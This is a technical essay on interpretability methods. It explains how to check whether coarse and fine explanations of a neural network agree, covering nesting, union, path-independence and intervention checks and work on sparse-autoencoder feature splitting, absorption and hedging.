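A flexible map may also have memorised the examples used to fit it, which a test on new inputs can reveal. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) builds a related idea into the fitting by choosing the map with the smallest worst-case error over a range of conditions near the observed ones. This is a compromise between exact transformations, which need hold under only one set of conditions, and uniform ones, which must hold under all. The resulting maps were more robust to changed conditions than those of earlier methods, but the work used linear maps between small causal models and was not a response to Sutter's objection. Testing on new inputs would not expose the wrong account of the addition network, because labelling pairs with their sums works for all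 numbers.

Having several levels suggests a further restriction, which follows from the results on chains but isn't a published test. A researcher could fit a map from the network to the detailed account only, then derive the coarse account from the detailed one by an explicit rule. This removes the freedom to invent a new map for each level. Suppose that, in the detailed account, a certain layer retains only a and b + c. The coarse account then can't place a + b in that layer, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 4) give the same values of a and b + c but different values of a + b. The map from the network to the detailed account still needs restrictions of its own.

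## Which checks follow for features and circuits, and how can each mislead?

Six checks can compare a coarse and a fine explanation of the same network. Interpretability researchers have published some of them. The others apply a condition from image analysis theory, and their formulas are inferences from that theory.

| Check | Where the formula comes from | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nested firings | published for latents | firings of all latents on the same text |
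| Fixed boundaries | inferred from hierarchical segmentation | both groupings of the same units |
| A fine origin for every coarse unit | inferred by reversing a published test | decoder directions or firings; for circuits, the units kept |
| Path independence | inferred from the semigroup property | matches between three levels |
| Labels that imply one another | published for latents | a written rule for each latent, and fresh tokens |
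| Agreement under intervention | published in causal abstraction | the network and a map between the levels |

Each of them can pass a bad pair of explanations or fail a good one.

### Nested firings

Let N(u) be the set of inputs on which unit u fires. If a fine latent f belongs under a coarse latent c, strict nesting requires N(f) ⊆ N(c). Trained latents rarely meet this exactly, so researchers measure activation coverage, the share of f's firings during which c also fires:

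cov(f, c) = |N(f) ∩ N(c)| / |N(f)|

If the coverage exceeds a threshold that the researcher has chosen, c counts as a parent of f. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) attributes this definition to earlier work and shows that it accepts pairs with unrelated meanings. In one example, a latent fires on 20 per cent of tokens, has no recognisable meaning, and points roughly in the direction along which activations vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents have perfect coverage with it. Chance would produce an overlap of only about 20 per cent, so correcting for the parent's overall firing rate wouldn't remove these pairs.

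In another example, the parent fires on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", and it has three children according to coverage. Two of them fire on particular kinds of time expression. The third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent is only very weakly active on these words, but the formula counts any value above zero as firing. Both examples come from a type of autoencoder in which a latent can fire only if its assigned parent does, so the architecture may account for some of the perfect scores. But Cao and colleagues report unrelated pairs in other autoencoders too.

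Their remedy is a second condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates f's firings from all other tokens, and take its direction p as the true direction of the fine concept. The decoder directions d_f and d_c of the two latents must both point towards p, so the pair's score is

r(f, c) = min(p·d_f, p·d_c)

The political latent gets a much lower score than the two time latents, and the latent that fires on 20 per cent of tokens also does badly.

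Coverage can also fail for pairs that do belong together. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to compare each letter's general latent, which fires on tokens beginning with that letter, with narrower latents that mostly fire on such tokens. In TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, average coverage was 0.41 with 40 active latents per token, 0.91 with 160 and 0.99 with 640.

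With 40 active latents, the general latent often does not fire because of feature absorption. Its score is usually still above zero, but enough other latents score higher that it is not selected. With 640, it fires on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so high coverage is no longer informative. The check therefore gives a false alarm at 40 and a false pass at 640. Zhang and colleagues recommend stating the sparsity with any claim about an autoencoder's structure.

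A rare latent can also pass by luck. If it fired 30 times in the sample and the parent fired every time, the true coverage could still be as low as about 0.90, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Colours and shapes

Even perfect coverage doesn't guarantee a tree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination:

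| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | red circle | red square | red triangle |
| **Green** | green circle | green square | green triangle |
| **Blue** | blue circle | blue square | blue triangle |

The rows and columns are the smaller dictionary's coarse latents, and the cells are the larger dictionary's fine ones. Training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary's solution because it needs only one active latent per object, while the smaller dictionary's solution needs two.

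Each fine latent has a coverage of 1 with two coarse latents. "Blue" and "square" overlap on blue squares, but neither contains the other, so no tree can hold both. The two dictionaries therefore fail the tree rule, even though each describes every object correctly. The failure shows only that the objects have two independent properties.

Each coarse latent is nevertheless a union of three fine ones. "Blue" fires exactly when "blue circle", "blue square" or "blue triangle" does. This suggests a weaker condition, which requires that for every coarse latent c there is a set S of fine latents whose firings together make up those of c:

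N(c) = U, where U = ⋃ N(f) over all f in S

Trained latents will satisfy this only approximately, and a suitable score is

J(c) = |N(c) ∩ U| / |N(c) ∪ U|

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls both when the fine latents miss some of c's firings and when they fire outside c. Zhang and colleagues use almost the same condition to define feature splitting, but they also require the fine latents to barely overlap with one another. Applying it to whole dictionaries, and letting one fine latent serve several coarse ones, is an extension of their definition.

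Under the union condition, an auditor who finds "blue" suspicious can still inspect the three latents it contains. But the coarse units overlap, so clearing "blue" also clears a third of "square". Adding up the coarse latents counts every contribution twice. If each of the nine fine latents contributes 1 to some effect, the six coarse latents have 3 each, which adds up to 18 instead of 9. There are also no merging heights, because an ultrametric requires a tree.

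It is debatable whether the small dictionary is the coarser one. Pairs of its active latents distinguish the same nine kinds of object as single latents in the large dictionary, so it is coarser only if one looks at its latents one at a time.

Real dictionaries contain latents with several parents. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries whose directions were close to those of several latents in a smaller one. In the autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues studied, a letter's latent typically fires when the letter is near the start of a token, even if it isn't the first letter. Tokens that begin with "tw" therefore tend to fall under both "t" and "w". Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing the tree with a lattice, in which a unit can have several parents. In the colour example, the overlap of "blue" and "square" is itself a fine-grained latent. But in practice, for 120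 pairs of latents that often fired together, the overlap almost never matched an existing latent.

Almost any coarse latent will pass the union condition if there are enough narrow latents. For example, if a dictionary had one latent for every word, every set of words would be a union of latents. Zhang and colleagues took the region covered by a letter's latent in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents, then counted the latents in the larger dictionaries that had at least half their tokens inside that region. With 40 active latents per token, they typically found 579, which covered 75 per cent of the region, with about two firing on each covered token. With 640 active latents per token, they found 39,400, which covered 97 per cent, but about 511 fired on each covered token, too many to explain much. A union score is therefore informative only if the researcher also reports how many fine latents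 it took and how much they overlap.

### Fixed boundaries

When a researcher groups neurons or latents, the fixed-boundary rule requires the fine account to separate every pair of units that the coarse account separates. The obvious score, the share of these pairs that the fine account separates, is almost useless because small groups separate nearly all pairs, even when formed at random. For example, if 100 neurons form 10 coarse groups of ten, 50 random fine groups of two will still separate 99 per cent of the pairs that the coarse groups separate.

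It is better to start from the pairs that the fine account joins:

b = (pairs that share both a fine and a coarse group) / (pairs that share a fine group)

This score is also 1 exactly when the fine groups nest inside the coarse ones. But random fine groups now score 0.09, because each neuron shares its coarse group with 9 of the other 99.

The rule also applies to stages of processing, which have an order. If a coarse account of a 12-layer model puts boundaries after layers 4 and 8, and a fine account puts them after layers 2, 5, 8 and 10, only one of the two coarse boundaries has a counterpart in the fine account. The accounts might describe different stages. The mismatch might also be a false alarm, if the boundary near layer 4 moves by a layer whenever someone repeats the analysis with new prompts. Researchers should therefore first measure how far boundaries drift at a single level.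 A fine account that treats every layer as a stage always passes the check, because it contains every possible boundary.

### Fine origins

Leask and colleagues published a test for latents that are new in the larger dictionary, which they use in their stitching experiments. A fine latent counts as new if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below some threshold with every coarse latent. They set the threshold to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 after exploring the data. The no-new-structure rule concerns the reverse, a coarse latent without a fine counterpart, so the check for it exchanges the roles:

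o(c) = max over all fine latents f of cos(d_c, d_f)

A low value can mean that the small dictionary contains an artefact, but it can also be a false alarm, as the colour example shows. Suppose that the directions for colours and shapes are all perpendicular, and that the direction for "blue square" is halfway between "blue" and "square". Its similarity with "blue" is then 1/√2, or 0.71, which only just passes. If the fine latents also specify one of several sizes, the similarity falls to 1/√3, or 0.58, and "blue" appears to have no origin. In the original example, the sum of the three blue latents' directions has a similarity of 0.87 with "blue", so it helps to compare a coarse latent with combinations of fine ones, as the union condition does with firings.

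A pass doesn't show that either dictionary is complete, because both may miss the same features and could still agree perfectly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test for such omissions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, although they explained 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, found 43 per cent.

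In circuits, the researcher can check membership directly. If the coarse circuit consists of MLP blocks and the fine one of neurons, two shares are of interest:

n = (kept neurons that lie in a kept block) / (all kept neurons)

o = (kept blocks that contain a kept neuron) / (all kept blocks)

The first share measures nesting, and the second measures whether coarse units have fine origins. Thresholds can cause false alarms in the second. Suppose a block has 3,000 neurons, each contributing 0.0002 to the behaviour, and the contributions add up. The block then contributes 0.6, but each neuron falls far below a threshold of 0.01. The coarse circuit therefore keeps the block while the fine circuit keeps none of its neurons, even though both measurements are correct. High scores can also mislead, because keeping the whole network at both levels gives a perfect score on both shares.

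### Path independence

With three levels, there are two ways to get from a fine unit to a coarse one. A researcher can match the levels directly or go through the middle one. In scale-space theory, the semigroup property guarantees that both routes end in the same place. For matched units, the corresponding condition is

m₂(m₁(f)) = m(f)

where m₁ assigns each fine unit to a middle one, m₂ assigns each middle unit to a coarse one, and m goes directly from fine to coarse. The score is the share of fine units for which this holds.

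Approximate matches don't guarantee path independence. Suppose a middle latent fires on 100 tokens, a coarse latent fires on 90 of them, and a fine latent fires only on the other 10. The middle latent covers all of the fine one's tokens and the coarse latent covers 90 per cent of the middle one's, but the coarse and fine latents never fire together. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If each step turns the direction by 40 degrees, both steps have a similarity of 0.77, but the fine and coarse directions can be 80 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.17. An auditor who followed such a chain would end up at a coarse unit that has little or nothing to do with the fine one.

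Ties between parents can cause false alarms. "Blue square" is equally similar to "blue" and "square", so a tiny difference can lead one route to the colour and the other to the shape. Keeping all parents above the threshold, instead of only the best match, avoids this. If a researcher has built the coarse level by merging groups from the middle level, the two routes agree automatically, so their agreement is not evidence about the network.

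### Labels that imply one another

A latent that fires on mentions of CNN might lie inside one that fires on news media. The description of the first should then imply the description of the second. Zhang and colleagues test this by having a language model write a rule for each latent and applying the rules to tokens that the model hasn't seen. Let R_u be the set of tokens that the rule for u accepts. The coarse rule should accept the fine latent's tokens, and the fine rule should reject the tokens on which only the coarse latent fires, so both of these shares should be high:

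accepted = |N(f) ∩ R_c| / |N(f)|

rejected = |(N(c) \ N(f)) \ R_f| / |N(c) \ N(f)|

The second share matters because two copies of the same label would otherwise pass. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to pairs consisting of a latent and the smallest other latent that contained at least 70 per cent of its tokens. In the control pairs, they replaced the larger latent with another of the same size:

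| The larger latent fires on | Pairs tested | Pairs that pass | Controls that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% | 0% |
| 1 to 10% | 37 | 32% | 0% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% | 0% |

In these dictionaries, 87 per cent of the nested latents lay under one of the broadest latents, so most of the nesting has no meaning that the labels could express. Cao and colleagues' latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens is an extreme case of the same problem.

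The 70 per cent is good evidence that specific latents often form meaningful hierarchies, but weaker evidence that the labels are right. In that group, the coarse rules accepted 81 per cent of the fine latents' tokens on average but only 35 per cent of the coarse latents' other tokens, so they described the part that the two latents share much better than the rest. Bad labels may also cause a failure. The language model could write a rule for 79 per cent of a random sample of latents, but only 26 per cent of the sample had a rule that passed a test on new tokens.

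A label as broad as "a piece of text" can pass too easily because everything implies it, so the test should also include tokens on which neither latent fires. The score depends heavily on how the researcher samples these tokens. A rule for the latent that corresponds to the letter "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, by a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly accepted tokens. Samples with equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens inflate the scores of broad rules, because they include few of the tokens that such rules wrongly accept.

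### Agreement under intervention

The score is the share of n tested interventions for which the condition from causal abstraction holds:

a = (1/n) · (number of interventions i with τ(L_i(x)) = H_ω(i)(δ(x)))

As before, L is the network or a fine account of it, H is the coarse account, and τ, ω and δ translate from the fine level to the coarse one.

The colour example passes the union condition perfectly but can fail this check. The small dictionary represents a blue square as the sum of two directions, "blue" and "square". Switching off "blue" leaves "square", so the object loses its colour but keeps its shape. In the large dictionary, the counterpart of "blue" is the set of three blue latents. Switching them off removes "blue square", so the object loses both its colour and its shape. An auditor who read only the coarse account would wrongly expect the shape to survive.

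Some interventions do not expose the problem. Replacing "blue" with "red" in the small dictionary turns the blue square red, and replacing "blue square" with "red square" in the large one gives an identical result. Interchange interventions, which use values from another input, are replacements of this kind. A researcher who tested only such replacements would find perfect agreement but could not infer from it what switching a latent off would do.

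A disagreement doesn't always count against the coarse account. Switching off "blue square" affects only blue squares, while switching off "blue" affects every blue object, so the fine intervention has no exact coarse counterpart. It should be left off the list of interventions, just like forcing a single voter's choice in a model that records only group totals. Removing a colour can also produce an activation that never occurs on real inputs, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it normally treats colours. A bad account can pass the check if the map is flexible enough to make any account fit, or if the list leaves out the interventions an auditor would use.

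### Empty passes and controls

Some explanations pass every check because they leave nothing to test. For example, the coarse level might put the whole network into one group while the fine level treats each unit as its own group. The fine groups nest inside the coarse one, which is formed from all of them and has no boundary that could be misplaced. Going from fine to coarse directly or through a middle level leads to the same group. Any label implies the coarse label "part of this network", and the network treated as a single unit responds to every input exactly as the network does. Merging algorithms produce more interesting levels, but they also guarantee nesting because each new group consists of old ones.

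This is why image analysts judge a hierarchy by more than whether it nests. Pruvot and Brun require nesting, then compare hierarchies by the energy of their best cuts, where energy combines misfit and complexity. One of the measures they describe is the area under the curve of this energy over a range of penalties for complexity, so a hierarchy has to do well at many levels. For circuits, a researcher could plot faithfulness (the share F of the behaviour that the circuit preserves) against the number of units kept, and compare the curve with that of circuits that don't have to nest. Measuring faithfulness at a single size isn't enough, because keeping the whole network always gives a perfect score.

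An empty pass can be hard to spot in real data. Zhang and colleagues mapped 1,628 human concepts, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", to sets of tokens defined by latents. In the strict version of their method, a latent counts towards a concept only if it fires on every token of that concept. This rule mathematically guarantees that inclusion between concepts is preserved. But in 96 per cent of the nested pairs, no latent fired on every token of the larger concept, so the method assigned that concept to the all-inclusive set. Zhang and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement to 70 per cent of tokens and used the smallest latent that met it. Inclusion was then no longer guaranteed, and the smaller concept stayed properly inside the larger one in only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 comparisons. In 39 per cent, both concepts had the same latent, and in 29 per cent they had latents that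 didn't nest.

Controls show how much of such a result to expect by chance. Zhang and colleagues replaced two-letter beginnings such as "st" with random selections of the same size from the tokens beginning with "s". Nesting failed for 27 per cent of the real beginnings but only 1.4 per cent of the random selections, so the small size of the concepts doesn't explain the failures. For groups of neurons, the corresponding control keeps the group sizes and shuffles the members many times. In the example with 100 neurons, the shuffled groupings score 0.09 on average, and a real grouping has to beat every shuffled score.

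Shuffling tests whether two levels are related, but it can't show that the network learned anything. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights helps test that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for single dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described what each latent responds to, then used the description to try to pick out the tokens on which the latent fired. For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. But the descriptions worked no better than chance when the network received new random numbers as input for each occurrence of a word, which suggests that much of the apparent meaning comes from the text itself.

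The one clear difference was that latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. If a random network produces an equally good hierarchy of labels, the hierarchy therefore probably reflects regularities of the text. The most informative latents to check are those that respond to many different words.

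Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They either fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest, or let the decoder directions move only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. Passing an intervention test is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right latents. However, the 0.8 limit still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting point, so the latents trained under it could learn a good deal. Neither set of experiments compared levels, so a researcher who reports that two dictionaries are consistent should run the same comparison on a pair of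 randomised ones.

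## Do the features of a small dictionary reappear, divided, in a larger one?

Researchers at Anthropic described feature splitting in 2023. Their example was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, and the larger had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, dictionaries of growing size would form a tree. But Leask and colleagues point to a second Anthropic report, from 2024, in which a large dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all. They developed a way to distinguish such new latents from split ones.

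### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes that double from 768 to 98,304. An autoencoder's output is a sum with one contribution from each active latent, so a researcher can copy a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which Leask and colleagues call stitching, and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the sum now includes it twice.

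Trying every combination would take too long, so they first sort the larger dictionary's latents by their similarity threshold of 0.7, calling those below it novel and the others reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for the two smallest dictionaries. They added each of the 1,536 latents in turn to the dictionary of 768:

| Latents of the larger dictionary | Number | Reduce the error | Increase the error |
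|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Of the larger dictionary's latents, 657 (43 per cent) were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 per cent. Two dictionaries of the same size matched on 94 per cent of their latents, so the randomness of training explains only a small part of the 43 per cent.

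The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold between them somewhat arbitrary.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary, so Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeds the threshold, and then swap whole linked groups. Most swaps slightly increase the error but leave fewer latents active. They move in small steps from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups.

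The no-new-structure rule forbids only coarse latents without a fine counterpart, so the novel latents do not break it. They show that a small dictionary omits some features and merges others. The counts above can't test the rule because, as Bussmann and Leask note, the comparison isn't symmetric.

Some reconstruction latents do not fit the tree because each closely matches several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" does in the example with colours and shapes.

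Other cases seem to fit the original account, in which features divide. In an exchange below their post, Bussmann and Leask mention a weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 latents that splits into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

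To find out how often a latent combines several features, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It reconstructed each direction from a few of its 2,304 "meta-latents", four on average. For example, the meta-latents for a latent that fires on Albert Einstein represent scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

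Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out that latent's description from five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary small dictionaries. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of its closest counterpart in such a dictionary, then retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of coarser ones, and that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

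If four components are typical, most fine latents have several parents. But a component of a latent's direction is not always a parent in the sense that the latent fires only where the parent does. Every "Einstein" token begins with E, so the meta-latent for words beginning with E could be a parent of the "Einstein" latent. The latent for the Android operating system, however, has "Californian cities" among its components, and Android isn't a city. The decomposition seems to mix category membership with looser association. It also explains only 55 per cent of the variance among the 49,152 directions, so it misses much of what distinguishes the fine latents.

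### A fruit latent that misses apples

A latent can also undergo feature absorption, in which it keeps its apparent meaning in the larger dictionary but stops firing on some cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose that a text contains 300 fruit tokens, of which 100 are "apple" and the rest are "banana" or "pear". A small dictionary has one latent that fires on all 300, and a larger one also has an apple latent. The sparsity penalty discourages both latents from firing on apples. If every firing has strength 1, the two latents add 300 + 100 = 400 to the penalty when both fire on apples, but only 300 when the fruit latent stays silent on apples and the apple latent also represents "fruit".

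Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the reconstruction doesn't suffer. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "fruit" and "apple", so that bananas and pears have the activation u and apples have u + v. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit latent | u − δv | u |
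| Apple latent | v | v + δu |

On an apple, the fruit latent then fires with strength 1 − δ and the apple latent with strength 1. The output is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

which is correct whatever δ is. The penalty is 200 + 100(2 − δ) = 400 − 100δ, so training has a reason to raise δ all the way to 1. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, and some quite different arrangement might have an even lower loss.

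The firing sets of the two dictionaries still fit together exactly, since the new fruit latent's 200 tokens and the apple latent's 100 make up the old fruit latent's 300. But anyone who reads the new fruit latent's strongest examples will see bananas and pears and wrongly label it "fruit", and a monitor that relies on it will miss every apple. Interventions also have different effects, because switching off "fruit" removes the fruit direction from apples in the small dictionary but leaves apples unchanged in the large one.

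Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they fired independently. But when feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not fire whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features.

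Absorption can also be partial. In another run, feature 1 fired without feature 0 in 5 per cent of cases. The latent for feature 0 still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 of its normal strength. Activation coverage would not detect this, because the latent still fires.

The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, a general latent fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off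 any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

This is strong evidence that the specific latent had taken over the general one's function. It also shows a weakness of sorting latents by direction. With a similarity of 0.12, the "short" latent looks almost unrelated to "starts with S", although every token it stands for begins with that letter.

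Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates.

Real cases are messier than the apple example. In one dictionary that Zhang and colleagues examined, the latent for the letter "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fires on "estanding", which begins with another letter. Across their dictionaries, about half the tokens that absorbing latents fired on did not begin with the letter in question. In this kind of absorption the two concepts only partly overlap, so the absorbing latent would fail a nesting test even against a latent that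 fired on every token beginning with "s".

### Too few latents

Latents become impure in a dictionary that is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging, which occurs when the dictionary has a latent for one of two correlated features but no room for the other.

The 300 fruit tokens show why. Suppose that there is only one latent. If it points exactly along "fruit", it reproduces the bananas and pears perfectly and misses the apple part of 100 tokens, for a total squared error of 100. Now mix a third of the apple direction into its output. Each banana and pear gets an unwanted third, and each apple still lacks two thirds:

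200 · (1/3)² + 100 · (2/3)² ≈ 22 + 44 ≈ 67

The mixture has the lower error, so training moves towards it. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because "apple" never occurs without "fruit" and the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

In an experiment with one latent and two artificial features, the second feature fired only together with the first, in a fifth of the first one's firings. The latent pointed about a quarter as much towards the second feature as towards the first. When the two features instead tended not to fire together, the latent's direction included a negative amount of the second.

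To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues took a trained autoencoder, added 64 new latents and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the parts that the new latents now cover. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with a copy trained equally long without the additions. In autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the effect was largest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents and shrank as the dictionaries grew, but it never reached zero.

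Coarse latents thus shift when the level of detail changes, as edges in a blurred image do. A latent in a small dictionary may have no exact counterpart in a larger one because its direction compensated for features that now have latents of their own. This isn't always a fault, since a coarse account may be right to include the weekday latent that points to the average of the days. But adding a hedged fruit latent to a model's activations to make it write about fruit would also push it a little towards apples.

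A larger dictionary has more absorption and less hedging. The number of active latents also matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite work in which too few active latents produced mixtures of correlated features and too many allowed degenerate ones. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree because each distorts the features differently, even if the network represents them in a perfect hierarchy.

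### Why the objective leaves no room for parents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives splitting and absorption from a single condition. It applies to dictionaries that minimise squared error plus the sum of the activations, with decoder directions of length 1. Take two latents a and b at an angle θ. Let b's lowest value be 0 and its average m, and rescale its activation as

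b̃ = b/m − 1

which is −1 whenever b is off. If no small change to the activations can reduce the loss, then −cos θ must lie between the lowest and the highest value that b̃ takes while a is off.

Let a be "fruit" and b be "apple", and suppose that "apple" fires with strength 1 on 1 per cent of all tokens. Then b̃ is −1 when "apple" is off and 99 when it is on. If "apple" sometimes fired without "fruit", b̃ would range from −1 to 99 while "fruit" is off, and any angle would be allowed. But if "apple" fires only when "fruit" does, b̃ is always −1 while "fruit" is off. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a distinct, more specific one that fires only when the general one does.

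Splitting avoids this by replacing "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", which never fire together. Absorption replaces it with "apple" and "any other fruit", which also never fire together. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the fine categories is "none of the others".

His theory also accounts for hedging. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

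The absence of strict parent–child pairs in such a dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies, because the training objective removes such pairs either way. Dorrell's results on a GPT-2 dictionary support this. On the kind of text used for training, no pair among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, on French text, a latent for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical latent did.

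The clean result on familiar text is weaker evidence than it seems. The condition depends on the range of the data, so a single stray token on which "apple" fires without "fruit" satisfies it. The experiment with 5 per cent exceptions also showed that distortion begins well before nesting is strict. The theory assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on the sum of the activations, so it doesn't directly cover TopK autoencoders, although Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those too.

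Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever ends. Suppose an activation has strength 1 along each of two perpendicular latents, which adds 2 to the penalty. A single latent pointing in the activation's direction would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. As long as there are latents to spare, giving such a combination its own latent therefore lowers the penalty. Splitting stops only when every direction in the data, measured from a central point, has its own latent. For points arranged in a cross, a dictionary of 30 latents used just four, one for each arm. A language model's activations have vastly more directions, so there is no natural finest dictionary comparable to the pixels in an image.

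Zhang and colleagues study the same effects by looking at which inputs make each latent fire. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. In the fruit example, "fruit except apples" meets this condition because apples stick out in a direction of their own. If the apples lay in the middle of the other fruit, no single ReLU latent could fire on all the other fruit without also firing on the apples.

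Identifying a concept may require several latents to fire together. In an artificial data set with one cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent identified the surrounded cluster with a score of 0.41, where 1 is perfect, while a combination of seven scored 0.89. A coarse feature could therefore reappear in another dictionary as the overlap of several broad latents, and a search for its narrower parts would miss it.

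### A test with known features

Both theories describe which dictionaries would be optimal or possible, but training may not find them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on artificial data whose features are all known. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. In some runs, some or all of the features formed pairs in which the child never fired without its parent.

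He trained autoencoders with 256 or 512 latents, using 20 random starts for each of ten settings. He counted the features as recovered if each of the 256 had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. He counted a merge when a latent was almost exactly a mixture of two features but not close to either. Theory predicts merges for nested features. With only two features, a parent and a child, the best possible dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of the two.

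None of the 200 runs recovered the features, and none contained a merge. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions matched no feature. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. At most 3.6 per cent of the features had a proper match. Splits, in which two latents matched the same feature, occurred only with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs.

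Doubling the training time in one of the settings made no difference. Plascencia also ran 3,300 fits across 165 settings with a more common training procedure, and again found no recovery and no merge. A third of those fits had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough, so the failure is not specific to one setting.

Yet these dictionaries were far from sparse. In the 200 runs, between 75 and 123 latents were active on a typical input, though the data contained only four to eight active features. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied have about 40 active latents out of thousands. Dorrell's argument and the absorption proof both depend on pressure towards sparsity, which clearly didn't produce sparse dictionaries in Plascencia's runs. A stronger penalty might not help, because the strongest one he tried produced some of the densest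 dictionaries. He used only the basic ReLU architecture and a single random draw of the 256 directions, and leaves open whether other types of autoencoder would do better.

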